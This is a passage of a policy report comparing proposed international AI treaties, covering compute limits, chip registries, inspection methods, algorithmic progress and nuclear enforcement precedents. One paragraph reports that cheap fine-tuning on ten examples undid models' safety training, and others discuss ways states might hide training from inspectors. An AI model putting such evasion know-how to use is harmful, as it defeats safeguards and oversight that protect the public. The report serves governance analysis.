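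States would have 120 days after the treaty entered into force to find these clusters, bring them into declared facilities and submit a register listing each chip's type, location and, where possible, serial number. They would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips. Owners would keep their chips, but the owner of a small cluster might have to move it into a shared facility and use it remotely, as cloud customers already do. Large data centres could stay where they are.

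The figure of 16 follows from the training limits. Scher and colleagues calculate that, at realistic but optimistic efficiency, 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP and about two years to reach 10²⁴. A secret run above the ban would therefore be impractically slow on unmonitored chips. But the same chips would reach the 10²³ limit for post-training in about ten weeks, so someone could break that rule without owning enough chips to be inspected.

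Article VI extends the controls to chip factories. Manufacturers would have to stop making AI chips wherever inspectors could not track production, and the treaty's governing council could cap yearly output. Parties could normally sell chips to each other but not to non-parties. Sales of chipmaking machines would need the council's unanimous approval even between parties, because a country could build up its own chip industry as a member and then leave. Article VII requires continuous monitoring of how the chips are used, and owners would have to switch off any chips that inspectors could not monitor well enough.

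### A ban on research

Limits on compute would not stop AI capability from growing, because better algorithms get more out of the same chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. Progress can also come in jumps. In the same research, the transformer, the design behind modern language models, accounts for a sevenfold saving in compute on its own.

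Article VIII therefore restricts four kinds of research:

- methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train
- ways to train AI systems outside monitored facilities or to evade the compute limits
- better manufacturing of AI chips
- faster or more efficient chip designs

The technical body would class each restricted activity as either "controlled", meaning governments must monitor it, or "banned", meaning they must prevent it. Nobody could fund, host, teach or publish banned research. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain legal as long as it did not advance general capabilities. Under Article IX, each state would need a domestic agency to explain the rules to researchers and penalise those who broke them.

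Open societies would probably find the restrictions on research the hardest part of the treaty to accept. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea", but argue that it is unavoidable because AI would keep advancing through better algorithms if governments limited only compute.

The main precedent Scher and colleagues cite for a ban on AI research is the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, under which information about making nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, produces it. It is still uncertain whether this rule is legal. In 1979 the US government tried to stop *The Progressive* from revealing how a hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether the rule violates free speech. A ban on AI research would also affect far more people than nuclear secrecy does. Scher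 and colleagues estimate that about 5,000 researchers work at the top AI companies and that around 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences. Much of the relevant knowledge is also already public.

A government could also misuse its new records of chips and researchers. Scher and colleagues accept that risk but think the present course is more dangerous, since one to ten people might otherwise control a superintelligence. This reply holds only if those people could control it, and Scher and colleagues think developers are not on track to make that possible. For readers who share that view, the better argument is that the alternative to the treaty may be extinction. Readers who consider extinction very unlikely have much less reason to accept a research ban.

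### Two states in charge

Article III sets up a Coalition Technical Body and an Executive Council. The technical body, led by a Director-General, would track chips, maintain the list of approved techniques and propose changes to the limits. In an emergency the Director-General could change a limit at once, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. The council would start with the United States and China as its only members, and they could add others later. Both countries would have to agree to any new measure, either could veto the technical body's decisions, and they would fund its regular budget.

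The two versions of the draft differ most over these bodies.

| | Current version | Popular version |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | Coalition Technical Body | International Superintelligence Agency (ISIA) |
| Executive Council | The United States and China at first | 15 members: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states |
| Decisions | Consensus, with a veto for each member | Usually a majority vote |
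| Role of other parties | May recommend amendments and attend review conferences | Each has a vote in a conference that sets policy and elects the ten |
| Regular budget | Paid by the council's members | Paid by all parties |

Scher and colleagues say that their council emulates the IAEA's Board of Governors, but that board has 35 members. Under Article XIV of their treaty, the council could also amend the treaty by agreement among its members, whereas an amendment to the NPT needs a majority of all the parties.

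This arrangement is defensible because AI changes quickly, and two governments can revise a limit faster than 190 can. The United States and China are also unlikely to let a majority of smaller states decide what their laboratories may do. But the other parties would accept restrictions that the two rivals could tighten or relax without them. Either rival could also block an inspection of its own sites, because inspecting a suspected site also requires the council's consensus. The current version is probably easier for the two leading powers to sign than the popular version, but harder for all other countries.

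Taiwan poses a special difficulty because it makes most of the world's AI chips and its political status is disputed. Scher and colleagues suggest copying Taiwan's existing nuclear arrangement. Taiwan is not a party to the NPT, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits IAEA inspectors under an agreement with the agency and the United States.

The treaty would have no end date. Scher and colleagues would consider lifting the restrictions once researchers had a multi-year record of solving alignment problems, which involve making an AI system reliably pursue the aims its developers intend. They also suggest waiting for strong controls on misuse. They think this could take decades.

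### Three other designs

Two years earlier, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti, 2023) proposed a shorter prohibition, with principles taken partly from the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention.

Miotti's draft sets a Danger Threshold of 10²¹ FLOP and a Moratorium Threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers and users of AI systems between the two thresholds would have to show their government that they follow suitable safeguards, such as risk assessments and outside audits. States would have to prohibit developing, possessing or using systems above the Moratorium Threshold. Read literally, this would have outlawed GPT-4, which the public was already using. The MIRI draft leaves existing models available. Miotti's draft would also ban human-level AI and superintelligence regardless of compute.

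The draft would commit states only to negotiate in good faith over an agency. In the meantime, they would enforce the rules themselves and meet at least once a year in Geneva to review the thresholds. The treaty would enter into force 60 days after the second ratification, so ratification by two countries with no AI laboratories would be enough.

A conditional treaty would allow frontier development until someone found a reason to stop it. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews earlier proposals and recommends this approach. It gives no FLOP figure; the AI safety institutes would set a compute threshold and could add other measures. For models above the threshold, the institutes or other public bodies would run tests during development, and auditors would check the developer's security and management. If the institutes found an unacceptable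 risk, the government would have to ensure that the developer paused.

Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement, his "NPT for AI", is a non-proliferation treaty, so it would restrict chip exports but not stop frontier training. He suggests that the United States, its allies and private companies could eventually carry out frontier training runs in one large joint project, which would leave them holding the most advanced systems.

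| Proposal | What it forbids | Whom it binds | Trigger | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Superintelligence, large training runs and research that advances towards superintelligence | All parties; non-parties lose access to AI chips | 10²⁴ FLOP for training and 10²³ for post-training; approval required above 10²² | The United States and China, through the council and their inspectors |
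| Miotti | Developing, possessing or using systems above the limit; human-level AI and superintelligence of any size | All parties, for civilian and military purposes | 10²⁴ FLOP; safeguards required above 10²¹ | National governments at first, with yearly reviews by the parties; later an agency |
| Scholefield and colleagues | Continuing to develop a model that poses an unacceptable risk | All parties, ideally including their armed forces | A threshold not yet set, followed by a finding of unacceptable risk | AI safety institutes judge the risk; governments enforce the pause |
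| Belfield | Exporting large quantities of advanced AI chips to non-compliant states | Exporting states directly, importing states indirectly | Failure to meet the international agency's standards | The agency, through a body he does not specify |

Thresholds from different proposals are hard to compare because they trigger different duties. Scholefield and colleagues list Miotti's threshold as 10²¹ FLOP, which is where his safeguards begin, but his ban begins at 10²⁴. They also report thresholds of 10²³ FLOP in a treaty by Tolga Bilge, 10²⁴ in the work of Trager and colleagues, and 10²⁵ in a proposal by PauseAI. Bilge would allow only a joint international laboratory to train models above 10²³ FLOP, and would allow nobody to exceed 2.5 × 10²⁵. This resembles the monopoly in the Baruch Plan, but with an upper limit. Scholefield and colleagues would not exempt an international laboratory.

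The conditional treaty looks like the most moderate of the four because it stops only models that the institutes consider too dangerous, but it depends heavily on tests that do not yet work well. Slightly rewording a test question can change a model's score, and nobody can list in advance every way a model might cause harm. The British institute has said that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. Luca Righetti, whom Scholefield and colleagues cite, says that a high score does not prove danger either, since a model that answers biology questions well may still be unable to help a novice build a weapon.

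The hardest case is a model whose risk the institutes cannot determine. Scholefield and colleagues write that developers should convince the institutes that a model is acceptable, which suggests that development would stop in this case. But they require a pause only when the institutes determine that the risk is unacceptable, which suggests that development would continue. Because the tests are immature, inconclusive results could be common. The treaty might then come close to a prohibition if such results stopped development, while developers could proceed much as they do now if they did not. The drafters would need to specify which rule applies before states could know what they were signing.

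The choice of testing institute also matters, because the most sensitive tests require deep access and security clearance that perhaps only an institute in the developer's own country could get. The American institute would then test American models, a Chinese institute would test Chinese models, and each side would have to trust the other's results. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors from both countries would attend every monitored run, which avoids this problem but exposes much more secret information.

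### What would a state get for abstaining?

The NPT offers non-nuclear-weapon states access to peaceful nuclear energy and a promise that the nuclear powers will negotiate towards disarmament. An AI treaty would need some equivalent, but the drafts contain much less on this than on the restrictions.

Under the MIRI draft, a party could own AI chips, buy more from other parties, run existing models and, subject to the training rules, develop specialised systems for uses such as medicine. Scher and colleagues describe this as an incentive to join, but most states can already do these things, so the benefit is mainly that members could continue to do them. This benefit resembles the NPT's export rule more than its offer of help with nuclear energy. The popular version of the draft provides for voluntary contributions to help members use safe AI beneficially, but Article III of the current version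 has no such provision.

Miotti's draft has one sentence on benefits, in which the parties promise to work in good faith towards distributing them globally. Like the NPT's disarmament article, it sets no deadline or measure of success. Belfield's proposal is more concrete, giving states that accept his agency's rules advanced chips and help in using them. His bargain is the closest to the NPT's, and it does not require states to give up frontier AI. In practice, few states could afford a frontier training run, and if the allied project went ahead, most states would be customers for a technology that others controlled.

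A serious objection to any agreement that requires states to abstain from frontier AI is that they would give up more than they do under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). A state that renounces nuclear weapons can still generate nuclear power. But the same frontier AI model might write software, help design a drug and plan a cyberattack, so a state without such models could fall behind in many industries as well as in defence. This disadvantage would grow as the models improved.

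What a state loses by going without frontier AI depends on whether every other state does the same. Under a non-proliferation treaty, a state that abstains falls behind the states that keep the technology, possibly permanently. Under a prohibition that works, no rival pulls ahead. All states still lose whatever the halted systems would have achieved, such as a cure for a disease that instead arrives twenty years later. But a country with no frontier laboratory gives up little that it has now, and in return the United States and China stop developing frontier AI. The nuclear-weapon states have never given the other parties to the NPT anything comparable. For most countries, this is the best argument for prohibition over non-proliferation.

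The leading states would give up the most. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty would forgo useful AI capabilities, end the American lead, burden industry and financial markets, and risk exposing secrets to foreign inspectors. In return, the United States and China would each get assurance that the other had also stopped. This exchange makes sense for a government that expects superintelligence to be uncontrollable, but not for one that expects to win the race and control the result.

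Scholefield and colleagues consider trade and benefit sharing the most promising incentives. They cite 2022 research by Steven Hoffman and others, which found that treaties have been more effective when they deal with trade or finance and include enforcement mechanisms. This favours Belfield's approach over Miotti's, which relies on good faith.

### The missing political will

Scher and colleagues say in their abstract that "there does not yet exist the political will" for their agreement, and they kept the sentence in the version published in July 2026. They believe leaders would act if they understood the risks, and that even a 10 percent chance of human extinction should be enough to persuade them. That may be too optimistic, since leaders could understand the argument and still put the probability far lower, or trust their own laboratories more than a rival's promises.

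Scholefield and colleagues suspect that the public and politicians may respond only to harm that has already happened. They therefore want companies to report incidents now, so the evidence is available when governments are ready to negotiate.

Scher and colleagues also describe how governments might reach their treaty in stages. The United States and China would begin with a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They would then exchange confidential reports on their most consequential systems each year and tell each other about large training runs in advance. After that, they would negotiate limits and test ways of checking them. The early steps would require few sacrifices and might be useful even if no treaty followed. The disadvantage is delay. Scher and colleagues think their limits would be sufficient if governments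 adopted them immediately, but might not be after further advances in AI.

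## Can compliance with an AI treaty be checked?

The main reason to doubt that inspectors could ever check an AI treaty is that anyone who has an AI model's file can copy it. Nuclear safeguards work by counting material such as uranium, which can't be copied. Supporters of a treaty, such as Scher and colleagues, reply that inspectors could watch the training runs that produce frontier models instead of tracking the files. These runs need thousands of specialised chips and enough electricity for outsiders to notice.

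Chips resemble uranium in that few suppliers control the steps needed to make the finished product. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that only ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced circuits, TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, and only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips use.

The comparison between nuclear material and chips is weaker when it comes to misuse. A state has to move declared plutonium to turn it into a weapon, so inspectors who find all of it in place can conclude that nobody has diverted it. But a state could break an AI treaty without moving any chips, because the machines that answer customers' questions could also train a forbidden model. Inspectors therefore have to know both where the chips are and what they are computing.

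Mauricio Baker, who wrote the 2023 study of nuclear verification, works out these tasks in more detail with Kulp and other colleagues in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which starts from a framework that the IAEA uses. Inspectors would have to confirm that a state has described its declared uses of chips accurately and that those uses follow the rules. They would also have to rule out undeclared uses, both on spare capacity in known data centres and at hidden sites. A state that wanted to cheat would exploit whichever of these four tasks the inspectors do worst, so doing three very well would not make up for failing at the fourth. The study is a RAND working paper without formal peer review, and it covers only activities that use thousands of chips for several months.

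### How long would a forbidden training run take?

A chip that does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second does about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a day. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in the MIRI draft treaty, takes about 29,000 chip-days. A thousand chips would finish in about a month, while 16 chips would need about five years.

The assumed speed is reasonable for an Nvidia H100. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) lists the H100's peak as about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, so the calculation assumes 40 percent of the peak. Developers can also train in less precise 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the peak and would cut the time for 16 chips to two and a half years. The two-year figure from Scher and colleagues corresponds to 8-bit arithmetic at half the peak speed. Each chip in Nvidia's newer GB200 server has more than twice the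 peak speed of an H100, so a thousand of them would finish in under two weeks. Because chips differ in speed, treaty drafts count H100-equivalents, meaning the computing power of one H100, rather than chips.

The calculation treats each group of chips as working alone. Rahman finds that limiting cluster size is not enough by itself, because developers can spread training over many sites, but that chip registries, whistleblower programmes and inspections together would make this much harder to hide. Distributed training is also improving. In simulations reported in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), training across distant sites ran at about the same speed as training in one place, whereas the conventional method slowed down more than tenfold. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) cites evidence that such methods work better as models get larger. A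 future frontier training run would still need the chips, but might not need to house them in one conspicuous building.

### Chip production and sales records

A treaty body could follow each new chip from the factory through testing and packaging to a monitored data centre. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose adding a global registry and identity checks on buyers. No treaty requires any of this yet, but outsiders can already trace most chips from public information. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, a research organisation, matched 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Investigators could probably trace all but about a million of the rest.

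The largest hidden cluster could contain at most roughly a million chips. These chips probably have many different owners, but a single owner with one percent of them could complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in three days. Even when a chip's owner is known, its location may not be. Epoch AI, which looked only for large sites, has identified the buildings that house 15 percent of the chips.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect tracking to be sufficient for new chips as long as the supply chain stays concentrated. A factory for frontier chips would currently be too large and complex to build in secret. Smuggling is the more immediate problem. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) describes a network that falsified shipping papers to smuggle at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips in about eight months. The US Justice Department has since broken up the network. At the 2025 price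 of roughly $500,000 for 16 H100s, $160 million would buy about 5,000 chips. A single operator with all of them could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in six days.

Tracking new chips leaves those already sold unmonitored. Scher and colleagues argue that these older chips matter even though new production will soon outnumber them, because the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not on their share of the total. They also doubt that voluntary declarations would reassure anyone, since the United States and China would each assume that the other was hiding chips.

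### Registers, inspections and satellites

States joining a treaty would declare their data centres, much as they declare nuclear plants to the IAEA. Governments might accept this more readily than expected. Baker notes that nearly all states agreed to disclose the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and that the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

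Inspectors could already visit the declared sites. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates periodic and surprise inspections as deployable now, though they are labour-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring. The most demanding level of audit would combine short-notice visits, destructive tests on sample hardware and constant monitoring for deception. The researchers who defined that level say it is "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

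Undeclared sites are harder to check. Data centres are recognisable in satellite images mainly by their cooling equipment, which is less distinctive at smaller sites. The descriptions in the table come from Koopmanschap and Barten, and the times come from the calculation above.

| Site, in H100-equivalents | Power | What a satellite could see | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled plant, unusual on a building of this size | 3 days |
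| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled units like those on hospitals and hotels | 1 month |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 9–10 months |

Joshua Clymer built an image classifier that found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four below that size. This is one small study, and Koopmanschap and Barten point out that intelligence agencies may have better methods than anyone has published.

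Electricity records have a similar limit. An estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide are above 10 megawatts, few enough to check one by one, but 10,000 to 30,000 are above 0.1 megawatts. Millions of ordinary businesses also use about as much power as the smallest sites. Inspectors would need the local utility to hand over its records, so a cheating government could withhold or falsify them.

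All these figures assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the upper end would be difficult to hide. According to *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026), nobody had previously investigated in depth whether inspectors could detect data centres on the seabed, and it is unclear whether such sites could be large enough for frontier training.

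The level of a treaty's threshold therefore greatly affects how well anyone can check compliance. The MIRI draft requires states to register any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, but satellites can reliably detect only clusters about 600 times that size. A hidden site with 1,000 chips would be too small for satellites to detect reliably, yet it could exceed the training limit within a month. Even a site with 10,000 chips would have to run for more than nine months to exceed Belfield's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, which would give inspectors longer to find it.

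### Checks on what the chips are computing

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to tell permitted work from forbidden work. The best method on paper resembles the IAEA's accounting for nuclear material. The operator would keep a record of every large job, including its code, data and results. Inspectors would rerun randomly chosen parts on computers that both sides trust and see whether the results matched. They would also estimate, from power meters and other sensors, how much computing the site had done in total. Any large difference would need an explanation:

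unexplained compute = total implied by the sensors − total in the verified jobs

Measurement error matters here, as it does with plutonium. At a site with 100,000 chips, a 1 percent error equals the work of 1,000 chips, enough to reach 10²⁴ FLOP in a month. Baker and colleagues accept that such errors could hide small violations, which is one reason they limit their study to large-scale activity. A cheater might also design code and data to pass the rerun, and Baker and colleagues list tests to catch this among the problems still unsolved.

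An alternative is a network tap, a device vetted by both sides that copies the data passing between chips so that inspectors can compare it with the declared job. Technicians could fit some versions to existing machines, but the strongest would require new hardware around the chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes instead recording the traffic between a data centre's clusters and the outside world. This would provide raw evidence of how the operator had used the chips, but someone would still have to judge whether the use was legal. The method is not meant to find undeclared sites.

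Manufacturers could also build the check into the chip, which would log its own activity for confidential analysis. Some of the necessary security features are already common because they protect against hackers. In principle, these logs would give inspectors the fullest view of what a chip does, but inspectors would have to trust the manufacturer. American and Chinese inspectors might each suspect hidden weaknesses in the other country's chips. States might also have to replace older chips that cannot keep a secure log.

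Simpler readings, such as power use and network activity, are less reliable. Scher and Thiergart (2025) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that an operator could probably fake them if inspectors had little other access. They suggest letting inspectors see the code while the site runs its usual approved jobs. The inspectors could record the signals those jobs produce and train a classifier on them. They could then stop inspecting the code as long as later readings matched the recordings.

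Baker and colleagues conclude that the verification layers built into or attached to chips will probably remain open to circumvention until research advances substantially. They found a plausible way to tackle every problem they identified, but most of these devices don't exist yet, and a plausible design hasn't been shown to withstand attacks by a hostile state.

### Whistleblowers and intelligence

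Methods that rely on people are the most ready to use. A treaty could protect and reward employees who report violations, and inspectors could interview staff and look for inconsistencies. National intelligence agencies could add information from spies, intercepted communications and hacking, as they already do for nuclear weapons.

People have exposed several important violations of past treaties. Wasil and colleagues recount that defectors revealed the Soviet biological weapons programme, and that in 2002 an Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's nuclear work, after which the IAEA inspected the sites. Both states had kept their programmes secret for years before they were exposed.

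How well this would work for AI depends on how many people a cheating state needs and how loyal they are. A project with thousands of chips needs engineers, technicians and suppliers, any of whom might talk. A smaller site employs fewer people and leaves fewer traces, so these methods become less effective at about the same scale as satellites do. A state can also choose loyal staff, threaten their families or tell most of them nothing about the project's purpose. Other countries also cannot easily check intelligence, because a government that accuses a rival may be unable to show its evidence without revealing its source.

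### Better algorithms make the task harder

Better algorithms keep reducing the compute that developers need, but every calculation so far assumes that a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP is always equally dangerous. If algorithms become three times more efficient each year, the rate that Scher and colleagues cite, a result that needs 10²⁴ FLOP today will need 10²⁴ ÷ 3³, or about 3.7 × 10²², in three years. If they become six times more efficient each year, it will need about 4.6 × 10²¹.

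The table applies several published rates to the 16 chips that the MIRI draft would leave unregistered.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Where the rate comes from | Compute needed after three years | Time on 16 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | Low end of a range from a 2024 study | 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP | 7–8 months |
| 3 times | Estimate used by Scher and colleagues | 3.7 × 10²² FLOP | 10 weeks |
| 6 times | High end of the 2024 range; main estimate of a 2025 study | 4.6 × 10²¹ FLOP | 8 days |
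| 9 times | Alternative estimate of the 2025 study | 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP | 2–3 days |

The range of two to six times comes from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The higher figures are from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, who combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability score. They assume that a model's score C depends on its training compute F as follows:

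C = k × log F + b

Here k measures how much extra compute raises the score, and b is the quality of the algorithms. The estimate of k is 0.168, the average across three families of Meta's Llama models, chosen because the models within each family differ in size but share a training method. At the frontier, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed score fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

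The yearly gain is very sensitive to k and, depending on the Llama family, could be anywhere from 1 to 50 times. At 1, the threshold would never go out of date, while at 50, after three years a single chip could reproduce the result within six hours. The highest values come from Llama 3.1, which Ho and colleagues trust less than the other two families but had no strong reason to leave out. The other two give central estimates of four and five times a year.

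A yearly average also hides large jumps. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72 percent of the measured gains, on a logarithmic scale and at 2023 levels of compute, to the switch from an older network design to the transformer, and most of the rest to a better balance between model size and training data. Inspectors might therefore see little change for several years and then find that one discovery had made their thresholds obsolete. However, the gains were much smaller for small models, so methods that save a lot of compute in a huge training run might save less in the small runs that are easiest to hide.

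If the required compute fell sixfold each year, it would be below 10²² FLOP within three years, and the MIRI draft requires no approval for a training run that small. The treaty body would have to keep lowering its limits. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel do so whenever a model reaches a given score on a broad set of tests with less compute than any earlier model. Each reduction would bring more sites under inspection. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to fail first, because inspectors can still monitor known chips individually as the threshold falls, but not chips they have not found. The research ban in the MIRI draft is meant to slow the fall in required compute, though nobody has measured how much it would.

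### Released models and later improvements

Controls on training come too late for open-weight models that developers have already published. Anyone may download, run and modify the trained parameters, or weights, of these models. Gomes reports that Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, hosted more than two million public models by 2025, and that people can run compressed versions of some on home computers. Inspecting data centres would not reveal this use.

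Modifying a model can take very little compute. Gomes cites a 2024 experiment by Qi and colleagues in which fine-tuning on ten carefully chosen examples, costing less than 20 cents, undid a model's safety training. No compute threshold could catch a change that small. The experiment worked on a closed model from OpenAI and an open one from Meta, so banning open release would not remove the problem as long as customers can fine-tune closed models. But the company that runs a closed model can monitor its customers or cut off their access, which nobody can do once a model has been downloaded.

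Removing a safeguard lets people use an ability that the model already has. Further training can add new abilities, and a model can often produce better answers if it uses more compute while answering. A limit on the original training run does not restrict further training or the compute used for answers. The MIRI draft limits post-training separately, but Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a major advance in the use of compute after training would seriously threaten the agreement. They also argue that governments must stop development before anyone trains a system that could cause a catastrophe simply by running, because governments would then have to control its use as well as its training.

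Gomes, by contrast, argues that tight restrictions on open models would push users towards smuggled chips and unmonitored services, and would leave poorer countries dependent on a few foreign companies. He would permit wide distribution of these models and place safeguards in the chips, supported by an international body similar to the IAEA. These safeguards could help with future data centres, but they would take years to affect the computers people already own, and Gomes lists older hardware among the unsolved problems. If a model is dangerous in anyone's hands, withholding its weights would be safer.

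### Inspection and secrecy

The checks that reveal the most about what a chip is computing could also expose the most secrets to a spy. An inspector at a nuclear plant may learn trade secrets, but someone who copies a model's weights from a data centre has the finished product. The data centre may also hold valuable algorithms and customers' private data, and if it is a military one, even the purpose of a computing job may be secret.

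Baker and colleagues would deal with this by keeping inspectors away from the raw data. Both sides would guard a small computing cluster, and programs on it would compare the records with the operator's declaration. Inspectors would see only whether the two matched. Nobody has yet built such a system to the standard two rival powers would need. Each side would also have to be sure that the other had not adapted the monitoring equipment to spy on it.

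Some checks require much less trust. According to Wasil and colleagues, foreign inspectors under the 1991 START treaty stayed at certain sites around the clock and searched every vehicle and container large enough to hold a restricted item. Inspectors at the gate of a data centre could do the same for chips without seeing any code, although chips are much smaller than missiles. They could also confirm that the operator had switched some chips off, which reveals almost nothing about what those chips used to compute. Koopmanschap and Barten rely on switching chips off when nothing else gives enough assurance. The owner then loses the use of expensive hardware, so companies have a good reason to help develop better methods.

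Baker is fairly optimistic that compliance can be checked. Nuclear negotiators also had to protect military and commercial secrets, and states eventually accepted inspectors close to very sensitive equipment. He also estimates that the direct costs of inspecting large-scale AI training would be similar to or lower than those states already accept for nuclear safeguards. Both conclusions depend on researchers first developing secure and affordable ways to inspect chips.

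### How long nuclear verification took to mature

The strongest nuclear verification systems all grew out of weaker ones. IAEA safeguards began with research reactors and only later covered all of a state's nuclear facilities. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before long-range missiles, where more was at stake. Safeguards also improved in response to failure. The IAEA adopted the Additional Protocol forty years after its founding, and only because Iraq had nearly succeeded in building a nuclear weapon.

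AI inspectors could not take that long. If algorithms became three times more efficient every year, after ten years a single chip could do in half a day what now takes 10²⁴ FLOP. The trend may well stop, but a treaty could not rely on that.

Baker therefore recommends starting with a limited system that has the legal authority to expand quickly once governments want more. Sales records, a register of large data centres, periodic inspections and protection for whistleblowers could come first, because they need no new technology. They would be a reasonable way to check a limit that only very large sites could break, but checking a limit as low as 10²⁴ FLOP would require much better methods for finding small hidden sites.

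## What happens when a state cheats, leaves or never joins?

Inspectors can report a violation, but governments have to decide how to respond. The nuclear and chemical weapons treaties have had few serious violations, and what went wrong was quite different in each case.

### Iraq, North Korea and Iran

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969 and accepted safeguards. After Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981, the government expanded a secret uranium enrichment programme, partly at Tuwaitha, where IAEA inspectors regularly checked the declared material. The inspectors did not discover the programme until 1991, after Iraq had lost the Gulf War and the Security Council had given them much wider powers. A UN commission then oversaw the destruction of Iraq's banned weapons. When Iraq obstructed the commission, the United States and Britain bombed the country in 1998. Scher and colleagues cite that campaign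 as a precedent for enforcing an AI treaty. The invasion of 2003 is a more troubling precedent. The two governments claimed that Iraq had revived its weapons programmes, although inspectors had found no evidence of a nuclear revival, and none turned up afterwards.

Inspectors quickly detected that North Korea was cheating, but governments failed to stop it. The country joined the NPT in 1985 but did not bring its safeguards agreement into force until 1992. Within months, inspectors found from samples that its account of its plutonium was false. The IAEA demanded a special inspection of two suspected sites, and in March 1993 North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty. It suspended the withdrawal a day before it was due to take effect, and in 1994 agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. That deal collapsed in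 2002 over a suspected enrichment programme. North Korea expelled the inspectors, declared in January 2003 that its withdrawal would take effect the next day, and tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006. The Security Council imposed sanctions, but North Korea kept its weapons.

Iran's case has lasted longest. After an opposition group exposed its secret nuclear work in 2002, the IAEA inspected the sites, and in 2006 its Board reported Iran to the Security Council, which imposed sanctions. Wasil (2024) recounts in *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* that the sanctions led to negotiations and then the 2015 Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), in which Iran accepted limits and extensive inspections in exchange for sanctions relief. The United States left the deal in 2018 and reimposed its own sanctions. Iran later exceeded the limits. By June 2025 it had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as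 much as 60 percent, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). That stockpile contains up to 265 kg of uranium-235, about ten times the IAEA's significant quantity.

On 12 June 2025, the IAEA's Board of Governors found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement for failing to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iran the next day, and the United States struck three nuclear sites on 22 June. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors by the end of the month. Iran and the agency agreed on new inspection procedures in Cairo that September, but Iran cancelled the agreement in November, according to the Iranian news site Tabnak's copy of the agency's latest report, *Text of Rafael Grossi's Report to the Board of Governors and the Security Council* (2026). A second American and Israeli war against Iran began in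 February 2026.

Before the first strikes, IAEA inspectors had visited Iranian facilities almost daily. *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that by 13 November 2026 they could not verify the location or condition of the highly enriched uranium, or account for another 8,599.6 kg of less enriched uranium. The agency cannot rule out that Iran has diverted material, but that doesn't show that Iran has done so. The agency has never inspected one enrichment plant, at Isfahan. *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile* (Weiss, 2026) reports that Iran declared the plant a day before a planned visit, and the bombing began on the day inspectors were due. *Grossi Rules Out Confirming That Iran's Nuclear Programme Is Peaceful Without Inspectors* (Asharq Al-Awsat, 2026) reports that Iran's deputy foreign minister has since refused access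 to the damaged sites until the war ends permanently and Iran's conditions are met.

### Syria and Russia

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. The OPCW oversaw the destruction of Syria's declared stockpile, but its investigators later concluded that the Syrian air force had used chemical weapons again in 2017 and 2018. In 2021 the other members suspended Syria's voting rights. Wasil notes that Russia, Syria's ally, blocked stronger measures in the Security Council. Inspectors gained much better access only after the government fell in December 2024 and its successors let them search for what remained.

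Russia has faced less scrutiny. In 2024 the United States concluded that Russian forces had used chemical weapons against Ukrainian troops and imposed sanctions. The OPCW confirmed that samples from the front contained a riot-control agent, which the convention bans in warfare, but did not say who had used it. Russia had already lost its seat on the organisation's Executive Council in a 2023 election. As of 2025, no member had requested a challenge inspection of another, although the convention had allowed it for 28 years.

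### Did the IAEA fail?

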